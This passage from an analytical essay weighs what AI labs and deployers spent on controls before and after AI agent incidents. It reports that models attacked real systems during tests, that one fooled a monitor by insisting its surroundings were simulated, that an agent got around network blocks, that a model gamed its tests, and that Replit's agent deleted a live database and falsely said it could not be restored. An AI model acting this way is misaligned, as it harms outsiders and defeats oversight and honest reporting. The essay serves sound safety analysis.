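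Outsiders bore the losses. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records after misidentifying the company as a fictional one with almost the same name. The third model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed that moment many times.

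### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents to see whether its existing monitors would have caught them. The two main kinds it tested were Claude Code's approval model and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the approval model would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
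| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes; it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model itself remarked on the harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's instructions, actions and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1 to about 50 per cent. Even if Anthropic had paid in January to have this monitor read every test, it might still have learned of the Mythos 5 attack from somebody else.

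This makes OpenAI's claim look weaker but doesn't refute it. OpenAI's agents often stated in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning excused its actions. OpenAI's system also examines the model's internal activity and actions, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning alone. But a monitor that catches agents whose reasoning admits to breaking rules may do much worse with agents whose reasoning concludes that nothing is wrong.

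Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably catch all these behaviours. It built these monitors after it knew about the first three incidents, so one would expect them to catch at least those. The older monitors' results are better evidence because some of those results are unflattering.

### The 150 engineers

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but by its own account this was not a response to these incidents. The wider effort began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work, before anyone at the company knew of the attacks. The January incident had already happened, but nobody had found it. Anthropic says it acted because its new models had become a target for capable attackers and because it was using far more agents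 internally.

This was a large investment in prevention with no known incident to justify it. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, at an assumed $400,000 a year each, their pay came to $15 million. Product teams also paused most new features, a trade that managers in Repenning and Sterman's cases found hard to make.

The spending still didn't cover the weak point. Anthropic writes that the work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, while a partner's test environment stayed open to the internet. Checking that a sealed environment is sealed before running an attack in it is a basic control that doesn't require predicting anything about the model. Still, those who favour waiting for incidents could fairly cite this case as an example of how hard it is to guess where a failure will come from.

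Anthropic had also spent money on training controls before July. In February it noticed that a model was learning to game its tests, so it discarded three days of training and went back to a saved version. Laboratories have rarely described rolling back a model itself. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for too long.

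After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests until its partners had agreed to practices such as verifying isolation before every test and confirming that each task has a solution. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, added monitors that can end a run, and agreed to let METR investigate. Anthropic had already paid for some controls in advance, but it didn't pay for these controls on outside tests until after the attacks came to light.

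### Deployers that lost data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had complained in the preceding days that the agent ignored his instructions and invented data. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered the records, though he lost time and some trust.

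The missing control was a separate database for development. Software teams have kept test data apart from live data for decades, so Replit didn't have to invent anything. Within days of the incident, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development and live databases and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit could have sold both as features before the incident, and building them probably cost the company less than the bad publicity did.

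In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, was using Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud. He wrote in a blog post that Claude advised him to keep the site separate from the systems that ran his courses, but he combined them to save an estimated $5 to $10 a month. The agent later ran a command that deleted both, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups.

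Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the database about a day later. Grigorev had declined to spend $10 a month before the loss, but to get their help quickly he had upgraded to a support plan that permanently adds about 10 per cent to his bill. He then turned on deletion protection, stored backups elsewhere, set up automatic test restores, and began approving destructive commands himself.

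Both men recovered because someone had already paid for a copy of the data, though neither knew beforehand that the copy would work. Without it, Grigorev would have lost work that no later spending could replace. The user in Vanlightly's Gemini example had no such copy and didn't get his files back. A tested backup therefore lets a deployer learn other lessons by experience and still recover its data.

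The new protections tend to stay with the firm that had the incident. Replit made separate databases standard for its own users, but Grigorev used other tools and lost his database to much the same mistake about eight months later. At Anthropic, after the clean-up agent's mistake harmed one team, a neighbouring team capped deletions. Gallagher found a similar pattern among homeowners after floods.

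### Judging with hindsight

The control that would have helped in each of these cases is easy to name because we know what happened. Before the incident, it was one of many the firm could have bought, and its alerts would have been mixed in with a large number of false alarms.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found six that attacked a real organisation, or one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. If each took half an hour to dismiss, the work would have taken one person 705 hours, or about 18 weeks. Staff who had dismissed that many false alarms would soon assume that the next alert was false too. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would have produced about 14 false alarms, or seven hours' work.

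A claim that a monitor would have caught an incident means little without the monitor's false alarm rate. A fairer test would mix the incident's transcripts with many thousands of ordinary ones and give them all to a monitor whose designers had never seen that incident. The designers would have to publish what the monitor caught and what it flagged by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic could run this test for each other with the records they already have.

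Incidents that controls prevented are missing from the public record. If on-call staff had stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, there might have been a short internal note about a misused package server, and no one outside would have heard of it. Anthropic provides rare evidence of controls working. It checked recent tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own isolation software to reach something outside, although models did use several configuration mistakes. This is encouraging, but it comes from one company's review of itself.

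Controls can also succeed and fail within the same incident. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. If the agent had given up, nobody would have counted the block as a success. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

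The published incidents are also a selective sample. Axios notes that Meta has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during testing, but a company that never searches its transcripts won't find such incidents to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover a model that its developer never released. Such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The companies that publish detailed accounts may also be the ones most willing to pay for repairs, so the spending that followed in all these cases doesn't show that companies usually spend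 money after an incident.

Even a thorough company can misread its own incident at first. On 30 July Anthropic described the three attacks as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that account, and now thinks the models had explained away good evidence that the targets were real. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even in replays that made it clearer the targets were real. A company relying on the first account would spend its money on isolation, but the revised account is a reason to spend some of it on training. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

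Anthropic has some evidence that training also matters. It deliberately trained a version of Claude in environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. The 38 per cent isn't a forecast, because the simulation was designed to make the attack easy and the training concentrated flawed environments that would normally be scattered among many sound ones. But the comparison had a control group, unlike the real incidents.
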